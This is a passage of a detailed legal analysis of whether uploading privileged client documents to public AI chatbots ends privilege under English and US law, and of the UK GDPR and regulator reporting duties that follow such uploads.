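The client is in more danger if the opponent obtains the advice. In *Webster v James Chapman and Co*, a 1989 case about an expert's report that one side had sent to the other by mistake, the court's starting point was that the benefit of privilege ends once the opponent has a copy. The court added that the law of confidence might still protect the document, depending on how a judge balanced the two sides' interests. By 2003 the courts were more protective. In *ISTIL Group Inc, Metalsukraine Corporation Limited v Zahoor, Reventox Consulting Limited*, Mr Justice Lawrence Collins reviewed the earlier cases and held that a court should ordinarily intervene when an opponent has seen a privileged document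 through fraud or mistake. He refused to do so in that case because of the public interest in disclosing wrongdoing.

It would be odd for a client to lose more protection when a solicitor uploads a letter to OpenAI, which has no interest in the case, than when a letter is posted to the Home Office by accident. The comparison is not exact, because the solicitor uploads the letter deliberately and is mistaken only about the consequences. But an opponent who later found the letter in a leaked archive would realise that the client had never meant to publish it, much as the lawyers in *Derby v Weldon* must have realised that the other side had disclosed a document in error.

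The dispute over Mr Partington's note was about how many outsiders can learn of a privileged document before it stops being confidential. By 2011 David Montgomery, a former chief executive of Mirror Group, had seen the note or heard what was in it, and at least two journalists knew about it. The court had no evidence of how any of them had found out, but nobody suggested that MGN had told them. Mr Justice Norris applied a test from a 1988 case, under which information remains protected until it is "in fact known to a substantial number of people". A small group of journalists and at least one investor were not a substantial number, so MGN kept its privilege. An ordinary upload falls far short of that threshold, even if one or two OpenAI employees read the letter while investigating abuse.

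Barclays came closer to losing its protection in March 2009, after someone leaked seven internal papers about its tax-saving transactions, six of which contained advice from outside law firms. The Guardian put all seven on its website at about 10pm. At about 2.30am the bank's solicitors reached a judge, who ordered the newspaper to take them down. Index on Censorship's *Guardian loses legal challenge against Barclays gagging order* (2009) reported that 127 people had opened the files by then. By the following afternoon bloggers were discussing where else to find the papers, and the court later heard that another source had published them.

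In *Barclays Bank Plc v Guardian News Media Ltd* (2009), a High Court judge accepted that a document would probably lose its confidentiality if it were generally available on the internet. But he thought Barclays had a realistic chance of showing at trial that the documents were not yet so widely available, and he continued the order against publishing them. He was influenced by the likelihood that any further copies came from the newspaper's own four hours of publication. The ruling was temporary, pending a trial, and he warned that the remaining confidentiality might "evaporate" within weeks.

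The judge also quoted a textbook by Paul Stanley, who argues that whether exposed information stays confidential depends on the type of information and who is likely to look for it. Sensitive personal facts can stay confidential despite some exposure, because the general public does not search specialist archives. Much less publication may end confidentiality if the information interests trade rivals or foreign intelligence agencies, who will search obscure places for it. Some asylum papers fit both descriptions, because they are intensely personal and the government the client fled may want them.

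The ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google searches in 2025 were in a similar position to the Barclays papers, and a client whose advice was among them would have needed to act within days. By contrast, a letter in a solicitor's chat history is not available to the public.

### The patent analogy

Osborne Clarke's comparison with patents could support the tribunal's result despite these cases. In patent law, disclosing information to even one person who is free to use it makes it public, but disclosing it in confidence does not.

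According to this argument, OpenAI is a member of the public, its terms let it use the text of the uploaded letter for its own products, and it has promised the client nothing. The letter would therefore become public as soon as OpenAI receives it, whether or not anyone reads it.

This approach is practical because a judge would not need evidence about server logs, staff access or what a model had memorised. Osborne Clarke thinks the courts might prefer such a clear rule even though users can change their settings. The part of the Mirror case that MGN lost also gives the approach some support. CMS's *Legal advice privilege* reports that remarks by the chairman of MGN's parent company at a shareholders' function were not privileged, even if he addressed them only to a small number of guests. Journalists were among his listeners. One explanation for the difference is that Mr Partington's note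 had leaked, whereas the chairman chose to speak to people who were free to repeat what he said. If so, the terms on which the recipient gets the information can matter more than the number of recipients.

But patent law and privilege have different purposes. Patent law prevents inventors from monopolising what other people could already use, so an invention counts as public if even one person was free to use it. Privilege lets clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and they can still do so when one outside company holds a copy that the opponent cannot see. The law of confidence also has its own test, which Mr Justice Norris applied. Supporters of the patent rule could reply that the journalists in his case were never free to use the note, because the law can bind people who knowingly receive a leaked confidence. That is a fair point, and it is harder to argue that OpenAI is bound in the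 same way, because its software does not alert anyone that a particular letter is confidential.

However, OpenAI is probably not "free to use" a letter in the patent sense. Its consumer terms limit staff access to certain purposes and do not give it a general licence to publish what people upload. The argument is weaker still if the user has turned training off. It fails even under the patent test if the firm has a proper business contract with OpenAI, because the firm has then shared the information in confidence.

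Patent law also disregards a disclosure made in breach of confidence if the inventor files an application within six months (Patents Act 1977, section 2(4)). A court that adopted the patent analogy in full would have to consider similar leniency for a client whose lawyer uploaded documents without permission.

The strict view is strongest against clients who paste their own solicitor's advice into a consumer account with the default settings, since they chose to share it and accepted the terms. They could still argue that they shared it only for a limited purpose. A client whose lawyer secretly uploaded the advice could argue that too, and could also make the stronger argument that the client disclosed nothing.

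### The Chancellor's speech

The most senior judge to discuss the passage in public is Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, who heads its Chancery Division. In a speech to the City of London Law Society on 22 April 2026, published by Judiciary UK, he quoted paragraph 60 and, like many of the law firms, said that the tribunal had "held" it. He was more guarded about the facts, saying that public AI systems "do not appear to be confidential" and that nobody can assume they preserve confidentiality, but that there "may be more to be said" about what happens to the information.

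This statement is weaker than the tribunal's. Someone who cannot assume that a letter will stay confidential has a good reason not to upload it, but a court deciding whether the letter is still privileged would have to find out what had happened to it.

Sir Colin was also discussing a different situation, whether privilege could ever attach to a conversation in which a person gets legal advice from a chatbot. If confidentiality is missing from the start, privilege never begins. A solicitor's letter that was confidential when written is already privileged, and the question is whether a later event has ended that privilege. The leak cases address this question, and Sir Colin did not discuss them.

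He then discussed lawyers who use AI to help advise a client. If the system is secure, he said, "it is hard to see how that could have an impact on privilege", because lawyers have always been entitled to consult other sources, such as textbooks on paper or online. The comparison is imperfect, since a lawyer can read a book without telling its publisher anything about the client, but it suggests that a senior judge sees nothing suspicious in using AI in itself. He did not define "secure", though he named two systems that the judiciary trusts. One is a secure form of Microsoft Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales. The other is a system that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house. He uses Copilot to check his own finished judgments for internal inconsistencies.

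Sir Colin's speech is not binding, and he said that his purpose was to identify live issues for the panel discussion that followed. Spencer West omits this caution. It calls his message on privilege "not ambiguous" and concludes, "One careless paste, and privilege is gone." Carter Camerons is just as absolute. Relying on the tribunal's decision and the guidance for judges, it writes that documents uploaded to a public AI tool "cease to be privileged", whether the lawyer or the client uploaded them. Neither firm mentions the cases on leaks and limited disclosure.

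### When the client asks the chatbot

A week before his speech, Sir Colin told the public version of ChatGPT that his builder had broken a window while fixing his kitchen, and asked whether he could sue. ChatGPT answered "yes, potentially", covered negligence, contract, remedies and the small claims court, and offered a more precise view if he supplied more facts. Sir Colin told the solicitors that privilege would have covered the whole exchange if the adviser had been a legal professional.

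Without privilege, such a conversation could become evidence. Osborne Clarke thinks prompts and answers will probably count as "documents" under the civil court rules, so a party to a lawsuit may have to disclose them to the other side. For example, someone who asked a chatbot about the weakest points in their case might have to hand over the chatbot's answer.

The main obstacle to legal advice privilege is the UK Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in *R (on the application of Prudential plc and another) v Special Commissioner*, which concerned legal advice from accountants. In 2004 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers devised a tax avoidance scheme, which it adapted for the Prudential group. A tax inspector demanded documents about the transactions, and Prudential withheld those in which it had sought or received the firm's legal advice. Five of the seven judges ruled against Prudential,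 although the same advice would have been privileged if a solicitor had given it.

The court recognised that "pure logic" gave no reason to treat lawyers and accountants differently, as Gayner and Price (2013) point out in *R (Prudential plc & Anor) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax*. But everyone had long understood that legal advice privilege was limited to the legal profession. A wider rule would require judges to decide which occupations count as professions, which of those ordinarily give legal advice, and how to treat documents that mix legal and other advice. Parliament had also passed laws on the assumption that the privilege was limited to lawyers, so the majority left any extension to Parliament.

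Lord Clarke and Lord Sumption dissented. In their view, privilege depends on the character of the advice and the circumstances in which the client receives it, and it should cover any profession that ordinarily gives skilled legal advice. A chatbot would probably fail even this test, because it does not belong to a profession. Their reasoning is still the most promising argument for changing the law, since ChatGPT's answer about the broken window was legal advice in character. Sir Colin took no position on whether the courts should extend the privilege, but he gave patent agents as an example of how the law can change. The courts refused to extend the common-law privilege to them in the 1980s, and Parliament did so by statute in 1988.

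People who plan to consult a solicitor may have a better argument for privilege. Carter Camerons describes *Aabar Holding v Glencore*, a 2026 High Court decision about documents passed between the employees responsible for obtaining a company's legal advice. The court held that these can be privileged if their main purpose is to identify an issue to raise with a lawyer or facts to give the lawyer. By extension, someone who uses a chatbot to turn a muddled history into a timeline for their solicitor might claim privilege for the timeline. Someone who wants the chatbot's answer instead of a solicitor's could not use this argument.

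Litigation privilege avoids the problem in *Prudential* because it does not depend on the adviser being a lawyer. It can protect documents that people create for themselves, if the main purpose is to prepare for a legal dispute. According to Osborne Clarke, the relevant purpose is that of the person who causes the document to exist, so a court need not ask what purpose an AI system has. The firm thinks it reasonably likely that conversations with closed AI tools can qualify. An asylum seeker without a lawyer who uses such a tool to prepare an appeal would have a plausible claim, but someone asking which visa to apply for would not, because no litigation is in prospect.

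Using a public AI tool can also put litigation privilege at risk, because that privilege requires confidentiality too. The lack of confidentiality counted against the defendant in the American case of *Heppner*. The "substantial number" test may not help someone whose conversation began in a public tool, since it concerns information that was already confidential. The people most likely to prepare a case with a chatbot are those who cannot afford a lawyer, and they are also likely to use a free account. Sir Colin said that AI often helps unrepresented litigants present their cases more clearly than he would have expected, and he saw a benefit for access to justice. On the strict view, those litigants might have to show their preparation to an opponent, while the opponent's solicitors could keep their own preparation private if they used a secure system.

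## How American courts have treated conversations with chatbots

In 2026, some American judges allowed one side in a dispute to read the other side's conversations with a chatbot, and others did not. The rulings differed partly because American law has two separate protections, which people gain and lose in different ways.

### Heppner's 31 documents

In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled on whether a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot were privileged. Bradley Heppner, an executive, was accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once it was clear that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers said he entered information they had given him and later shared the results with them, but they had not told him to use Claude. FBI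 agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to inspect the documents until the judge had ruled.

Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He believed that no American court had faced the question before. He explained that attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, if they intend to keep them confidential and do so. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat Heppner's claim of privilege over the documents.

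They also failed on confidentiality, because of the terms Heppner had accepted. Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs and used them to train Claude. The company also reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, and in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He cited the January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which another judge of the same court found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats that they voluntarily give to OpenAI and that OpenAI keeps in the normal course of business.

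Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers maintained that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an outside professional who helps a lawyer advise a client.

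A footnote in the opinion comes closest to the situation in UK v SSHD. Heppner's lawyers had suggested in passing that the documents were privileged because they contained information from the lawyers. Rakoff replied that even if some of that information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as if he had shared it with any other third party.

### Two American protections and their English counterparts

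Attorney-client privilege roughly corresponds to legal advice privilege in England. The American work-product doctrine is closer to litigation privilege because it covers material that people prepare for a current or expected lawsuit. But it is weaker in one respect, because an opponent can sometimes obtain ordinary work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. An English judge does not weigh the opponent's need against a valid claim to privilege. American courts give stronger protection to "opinion work product", which reveals what a lawyer thinks about the case.

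In another respect, work-product protection is stronger than either English privilege. A client who voluntarily tells an outsider about a lawyer's advice usually waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection normally survives disclosure unless the material goes to an opponent or becomes much more likely to reach one. English litigation privilege has no such rule, because it depends on confidentiality.

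Rakoff refused work-product protection because he thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had not created the documents at his lawyers' request, and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, although they affected it later. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from his own court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, in which a magistrate judge had protected a party's litigation material without proof that a lawyer directed the work.

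Rakoff therefore did not need to decide whether using Claude would have waived work-product protection, though some accounts of the case are unclear on this. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using public AI tools waives that protection. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the decision, reports that Heppner waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. But Rakoff discussed waiver only in relation to attorney-client privilege. He disagrees with other judges about whether a client can create work product without a lawyer's involvement.

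### The litigant without a lawyer

On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused a similar request in Michigan. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti's first reason for refusing was that Gilbarco had made its request 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence.

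He then gave alternative reasons. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares for litigation, even if no lawyer prepared it. Warner's use of AI was at most marginally relevant to the case. She also had not waived protection by using ChatGPT, because she had not disclosed the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti called such programs "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

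Warner had no lawyer to direct her, and she could rely on the narrower waiver rule for work product. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. One of the cases he cited confirms that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives that privilege, so his ruling is little help to someone who pastes a lawyer's letter of advice into ChatGPT.

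Patti's description of chatbots as tools is also incomplete. National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) points out that a chatbot, unlike a word processor, sends text to a company's servers, where the company can store and reuse it. Patti did not discuss OpenAI's terms. He didn't need to in order to decide the work product question, because a company can keep a copy for its own purposes without the opponent seeing it.

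Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell defended this approach more fully on 30 March in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). Archie Morgan, also representing himself, was suing his former employer for discrimination. The judge accepted that public chatbots collect data for training, but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy. She asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality because Google hosts their messages. She also observed that chatbots simulate empathy and encourage people to reveal sensitive information, and that people often do not understand what happens to it.

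Rakoff had considered a similar comparison with online word processing and rejected it, because using such software does not make a document privileged. That reasoning answers the claim that talking to Claude creates privilege, but it is a weaker answer to the question of whether storing an already privileged document with a technology company destroys the protection.

Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule expressly covers a party's own preparation. Heppner had also acted independently of his lawyers, while a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

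She was much stricter about the employer's confidential documents. Morgan appeared to have put some into an AI tool already, so she ordered him to name the tool. She barred both sides from putting such documents into any AI tool unless a contract required the provider not to train on them, not to pass them on unnecessarily, and to delete them on request. She recognised that this would rule out most free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

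In the same order, a judge found that a litigant's own notes could stay protected when entered into a public chatbot, but that other people's confidential information should not be entered into one. The Upper Tribunal did not separate the two questions in this way.

### Later rulings

Two courts preferred the *Warner* and *Morgan* approach in early June. National Law Review describes a Texas case, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations of a company's principal, who was not a lawyer. He protected all but a few pages under a state rule that covers material prepared "by or for a party", and rejected the opposing side's argument based on *Heppner*. But he ordered the company to list the documents from the lawsuit that it had shared with ChatGPT. That list could expose the company to a complaint that it had mishandled its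 opponent's confidential papers.

The next day, in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), New York state judge Rhonda Fischer cancelled a subpoena that the plaintiffs had sent directly to OpenAI. It demanded the prompts, uploads and answers of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. Fischer found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

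A Massachusetts judge reached the opposite conclusion on 16 June. The case, described in Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026), arose from a dispute over the sale of a petrol station. Earl Shealy forwarded a letter alleging default to his romantic partner, who uploaded documents to ChatGPT, generated a reply and other papers, and emailed them back. She testified that she had merely been "like a Xerox". Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered Shealy's side to hand over the material because the partner was not his representative and no lawyer had directed her. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that the judge thought the case closer to *Heppner* than to *Morgan*, because Shealy had sophisticated lawyers who played no part in his decision to ask for ChatGPT's help.

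Squires-Lee also called AI "a tool, not a person". Patti had concluded from this that Warner had not disclosed her work to anyone who mattered, but Squires-Lee concluded that ChatGPT's output could not reveal the mental impressions of a lawyer or other representative, and so could not be opinion work product. The phrase is therefore of little help until a court identifies which protection is at issue.

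A Florida court took a middle position on 21 October. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach was suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation and sought his AI conversations. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), which tracks these cases, the court held that work-product protection does not require a lawyer's direction, but refused to protect the conversations as a whole. Boteach could still claim protection for particular documents if he provided evidence that he had prepared them for litigation. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may obtain some of the conversations because they could show whether he intended to harm it, which matters for punitive damages. This document-by-document approach is more convincing than a general rule about chatbots, because one account can contain both a draft legal argument and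 an angry message about the opponent.

On 2 December a court in Kansas considered whether giving an AI program access to documents counts as submitting them. Robinson (2026) describes the case in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Airbnb had brought a trademark claim against Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. A court order required either side to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the other's confidential documents to an AI tool. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive but gave Codex, an OpenAI program, access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving Codex access counted as submission, and barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material. His account was at least at the Business level, but he had not certified the safeguards and admitted that he could not vouch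 for the provider's backups.

Wieland was interpreting a court order, so her ruling doesn't decide whether such access would affect privilege. It is still relevant to the Upper Tribunal's warning about uploads, because a solicitor who lets an AI agent open a folder of client files may expose far more than one who pastes in a single letter.

National Law Review observed in June that no American appeal court had ruled on these questions. The Massachusetts, Florida and Kansas decisions that followed also came from trial-level judges, so they do not settle the law even in the United States.

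### What an English court could use

None of these cases involved a lawyer putting a client's papers into a consumer chatbot. The nearest is an older California ruling. Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal judge treated the ChatGPT prompts lawyers wrote for a copyright case as opinion work product, and found that including some of the results in the complaint had not waived the protection. The ruling helps a solicitor who wants to keep a prompt private, but the prompts in that case were tests of ChatGPT rather than client letters.

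English judges could usefully follow Rakoff in reading the provider's terms. He identified which version of the policy he was applying and what disclosures it allowed, while the Upper Tribunal did not examine any provider's terms. The disclosures mattered in Heppner's case because his opponent was the government. An immigration client is in a similar position because the opponent is the Home Secretary.

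Even Rakoff's reading may have been too general. According to the legal commentary site Verdict, one critic objects that Rakoff did not examine the terms, account type and training preferences that governed Heppner's use. An English court would need that information too.

In Rakoff's view, Heppner's conversations were never privileged because no lawyer took part in them. This first ground would not apply to Mr Mohammed's emails, which were probably privileged before the upload. Only Rakoff's footnote on waiver deals with information that was already privileged, and there the client had shared it himself.

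The footnote also conflicts with English law on limited disclosure. Rakoff treated sharing with any third party as a waiver, but in *Berezovsky* the Court of Appeal let a client keep privilege in papers he had shared with an ally for particular purposes. An English judge who followed the footnote would have to explain why a chatbot provider should be treated differently from such an ally, perhaps because the provider's terms let it use the papers for its own purposes.

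An English court could not simply adopt the requirement that a lawyer direct the work, because litigation privilege does not depend on it. Heppner might therefore have had a better claim in England, though he would still have had to overcome the confidentiality problem. Patti's rule that only disclosure to an opponent matters would solve that problem, but it belongs to the work-product doctrine and has no direct English equivalent.

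Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, accept the result in *Heppner* but consider its reasoning flawed and broader than the case required. They argue that under that reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose attorney-client privilege. The example is particularly relevant to immigration work, where a client with little English may paste a solicitor's letter into ChatGPT to understand it. On Rakoff's reasoning, that client has probably waived privilege in the letter. An English court could instead treat the translation as disclosure for a limited purpose, though the provider's terms would again be an obstacle.

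## Data protection law and the duty to report

Mr Mohammed told the Upper Tribunal that his uploads were a data breach, and the judges recorded this without examining it. People use "data breach" for almost any mishandling of personal information, but the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, defines a "personal data breach" more narrowly and has specific rules for reporting one. An upload can therefore break the regulation without being a personal data breach.

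### The firm, the provider and the contract

The UK GDPR applies to information about identifiable living people. An organisation that decides why and how to use that information is a controller, and one that handles it on a controller's behalf, as Microsoft does when it provides Copilot to work accounts, is a processor. TMF was presumably the controller of its clients' letters. OpenAI decides for itself to train its models on consumer chats, which makes it a controller for at least that purpose.

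Under Article 28, a controller needs a written contract with any processor. The processor must promise to act only on the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Consumer terms that let the provider train on uploaded text do not meet these conditions.

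The firm gains little by arguing that OpenAI is a controller and that Article 28 therefore does not apply. It would then need a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for giving the letter to another controller, and would have to tell clients who receives their data. Writing clearly to clients is a legitimate interest, but the firm would struggle to show that the upload was necessary if a workplace tool could have done the same job.

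Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Lawyers can use such data when they need it for a legal claim, which covers using a client's account of torture to draft an appeal, but probably not to train a commercial model. The law firm Foot Anstey's *ICO warning on AI data privacy risks* summarises the ICO's questions for users of generative AI, which include whether they have prepared an impact assessment and how they will limit unnecessary processing.

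OpenAI stores content in the United States and elsewhere, so uploading the letter also raises the separate problem of sending it abroad. The firm needs either a destination that the UK government has approved or another safeguard, such as the ICO's standard contract clauses. For the United States, the approval covers only companies that have joined the UK-US data bridge. Under the general test, as restated in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, protection abroad must not be materially lower than in the UK. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), most of the Act's remaining data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, after Mr Mohammed's uploads.

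If he used a personal account with default settings, he probably broke several of these rules.

### Unlawful use and a breach of security

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A company that keeps customer records for years longer than it needs them is breaking the law, but it has no breach to report because its security has not failed.

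An upload is harder to classify as a personal data breach. *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, counts both deliberate and accidental incidents as breaches, and gives the example of someone passing on data without proper authorisation. Pasting a client's letter into ChatGPT despite the firm's ban fits that example well.

Mr Mohammed's case is less clear, because he told the tribunal that TMF occasionally used AI to summarise decision letters. If the firm authorised the uploads, it could argue that it made an unlawful decision about its clients' data but that nobody breached its security. The ICO could reply that a firm cannot authorise what the law forbids, and that sending sensitive letters to a service without a proper contract is itself a security failure. No English court appears to have decided the point.

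The firm's argument would have the odd result that a firm that banned uploads might have to report one disobedient employee, while a firm that encouraged them would have nothing to report. The government's guidance for schools, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools*, also cautiously favours a broader reading, warning that using personal data to train an AI tool "could result in a data breach". A law firm would be unwise to rely on the narrow definition.

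### Notification step by step

A controller that discovers a personal data breach has three duties, each with its own threshold: to tell the regulator, to tell the people affected, and to keep a record. The ICO's *Personal data breaches* explains when the first two apply, and a briefing of the same name from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, adds the third.

| Duty | When it applies | Time limit |
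|---|---|---|
| Keep an internal record | Every personal data breach | No fixed period |
| Report to the ICO | Unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| Tell the people affected | If the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them | Without undue delay |

The firm first has to establish which documents someone uploaded, to what kind of account and with what settings. The 72-hour limit for reporting includes nights and weekends. If Mr Mohammed first recognised a breach at his hearing on Wednesday 15 October 2025, the time ran out that Saturday. The judges issued their decision, with its advice about the ICO, 30 days later. A firm that misses the limit must still report and explain the delay, and a firm that doesn't yet have all the facts can supply them in stages.

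The firm must then assess how likely the upload is to harm the client, and how badly. According to the ICO's *Responding to a Cybersecurity Incident*, an organisation must report unless it can show that a risk is unlikely. A solicitor might be able to show this for a letter about a missing bank statement, after removing the client's details, turning training off and deleting the chat the same day. It would be much harder for an asylum refusal uploaded under the default settings, because a leak may be improbable but could have grave consequences for the client. LegalVision's *Key privacy considerations using ChatGPT*, a law firm's guide, recommends treating anything entered into the tool as potentially permanent.

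The duty to tell clients has a higher threshold. A copy on OpenAI's servers may not create a high risk, but an asylum letter that appears in Google's search results almost certainly does. Even below that threshold, the SRA's code for individuals requires solicitors to be honest with clients when things go wrong. Mr Mohammed promised to inform his clients, which his professional duty required even if the UK GDPR may not have.

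The report to the ICO need not include the letters themselves. The ICO's *Reporting processes* lists the minimum contents:

- the nature of the breach;
- the number of people and records affected;
- a contact point;
- the likely consequences;
- the steps the firm has taken or will take in response.

The ICO may close many breach reports without investigating them. Its *Assessing breaches in depth guide*, a 2023 training document, told staff that they could close a case at the initial stage with advice or refer it for investigation. Their target was to do one or the other with 80% of reports within 30 days.

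A firm that decides not to report must still record the breach, its effects and the action it took. The ICO can ask to see that record.

### The tribunal's "in any event"

The Upper Tribunal said in paragraph 60 that an upload of confidential documents to a public AI tool should "in any event" be referred to the ICO. The UK GDPR does not require a report in every case. It contains no general duty to report unlawful uses of data, and the duty to notify a personal data breach does not apply where the breach is unlikely to create a risk. The ICO's breach rules also do not cover confidential documents that contain no personal data, such as a company's pricing plan with no names in it. Any duty to notify falls on the controller. A judge who learns of the upload has no such duty but may choose to alert the regulator.

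Paragraph 21, in which the judges advised lawyers to consult the ICO, is closer to the law. The stricter version makes some sense as practical advice, because immigration files are sensitive and a firm that doesn't report an upload must be able to justify its decision. But a solicitor who reasonably concludes that an upload was unlikely to create a risk does not break the UK GDPR by recording it internally without reporting it.

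The judges' references to the ICO now apply to its successor, the Information Commission. DCMS's announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (30 September 2026) confirms that the regulator's role and powers are unchanged.

The regulator, the ICO, has been less severe than the tribunal about AI at work. When the BBC asked about law firms, the ICO replied that organisations should not ban AI and drive staff to use it "under the radar", but should offer them tools that meet data protection obligations. In a blog post on the same subject, the ICO said a blanket ban was unlikely to be enough by itself and suggested training staff on the risks.

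### The £60,000 fine

No ICO fine or other enforcement action over an upload to an AI tool appears to have become public by early December 2026. *AI privacy risks put users and small firms on notice*, an article on the technology site Tech Defused, also reports no fines specifically over generative AI prompts, but notes that the ICO's existing powers cover the misuse of personal data in AI systems.

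The ICO fined DPP Law, a firm with five offices that does criminal and family work, £60,000 after a serious data breach. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reports that in June 2022 attackers got in through an administrator account for an old case management system. The firm had set up the account in 2001 and no longer knew its password, but the account still had unrestricted access across the network. The attackers published highly sensitive details of 682 clients on the dark web. DPP learned of this from the National Crime Agency and notified the ICO 43 days after the attack.

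In November 2026 the First-tier Tribunal's General Regulatory Chamber upheld the fine. It found the firm negligent in its security and in reporting late. DPP's small size and reliance on specialist suppliers did not excuse it. The judges thought the penalty should also encourage other firms to assess the risks of depending on outside suppliers.

A solicitor who uploads a few letters to ChatGPT is in a very different position from DPP. The solicitor chooses to send the letters to a known company that normally keeps them private, whereas DPP's clients suffered a criminal attack followed by publication of their data. Fewer people are also likely to be affected. The cases are more alike if the data is equally sensitive, or if the firm knows what happened and delays its report. A lawyer who has read the tribunal's warning would also find it hard to plead ignorance.

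The £60,000 is far below the legal maximum. The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main data protection principles or the rules on sensitive data and foreign transfers. The limit is £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report a breach or to have an Article 28 contract. Unlawfully sharing a client's letter can therefore carry a higher maximum penalty than failing to report the breach.

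### Reporting to the SRA and the IAA

A report to the ICO does not discharge a solicitor's duty to report to the SRA. According to the SRA's *Reporting and notification obligations*, solicitors must report facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach of its rules, including their own breaches. They must also promptly report matters that the SRA ought to know about so that it can investigate whether a serious breach has occurred. Firms and their compliance officers have matching duties.

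The duty to report depends on how serious the breach is, and the SRA expects solicitors to use their judgement. A single upload of a letter that identifies nobody would probably not qualify. Months of uploading asylum files to a personal account probably would, as would concealing the practice from clients. A firm may investigate before deciding, but the SRA wants a report as soon as possible once the firm knows it must make one. The regulator is unlikely to act against someone who decided not to report after careful analysis, and it treats reporting and cooperation as significant mitigation. In paragraph 21, by contrast, the judges wrote of "needing" to tell the regulator about any such upload, without mentioning seriousness.

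It is less certain whether immigration advisers have a duty to report, because the judges cited no reporting rule from the IAA's code. The SRA's reporting rules apply to an adviser who is also a solicitor, as Mr Mohammed is, but not to one regulated only by the IAA. Reporting a serious upload is still prudent for an adviser regulated only by the IAA, because the IAA decides who is fit to give immigration advice and may think worse of an adviser who hid the problem.

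### Privileged material after *Carter-Ruck*

A lawyer who reports an upload may want to enclose the documents. On 21 September 2026, the High Court limited what the SRA can demand in *Carter-Ruck v Solicitors Regulation Authority*. The SRA was investigating how the law firm Carter-Ruck had acted for Mohamed Amersi in data protection and defamation claims, and used section 44B of the Solicitors Act 1974 to demand documents from his files. The firm and Mr Amersi asked the court to declare that this power did not cover privileged material.

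According to the SRA's *Case Summary*, an agreed outline of the arguments, the claimants relied on the principle that a statute overrides privilege only by express words or necessary implication, and argued that section 44B contained neither. The SRA replied that Parliament had meant it to see solicitors' whole files, and that it had worked on that basis for decades. It also argued that it did not infringe clients' privilege, because it kept the material confidential and could use it only against the lawyer. Mr Justice Butcher rejected both arguments. An earlier Court of Appeal decision bound him on the second, according to Legal Futures' *Carter-Ruck appeal set for April as SRA reviews 1,000 cases* (2026).

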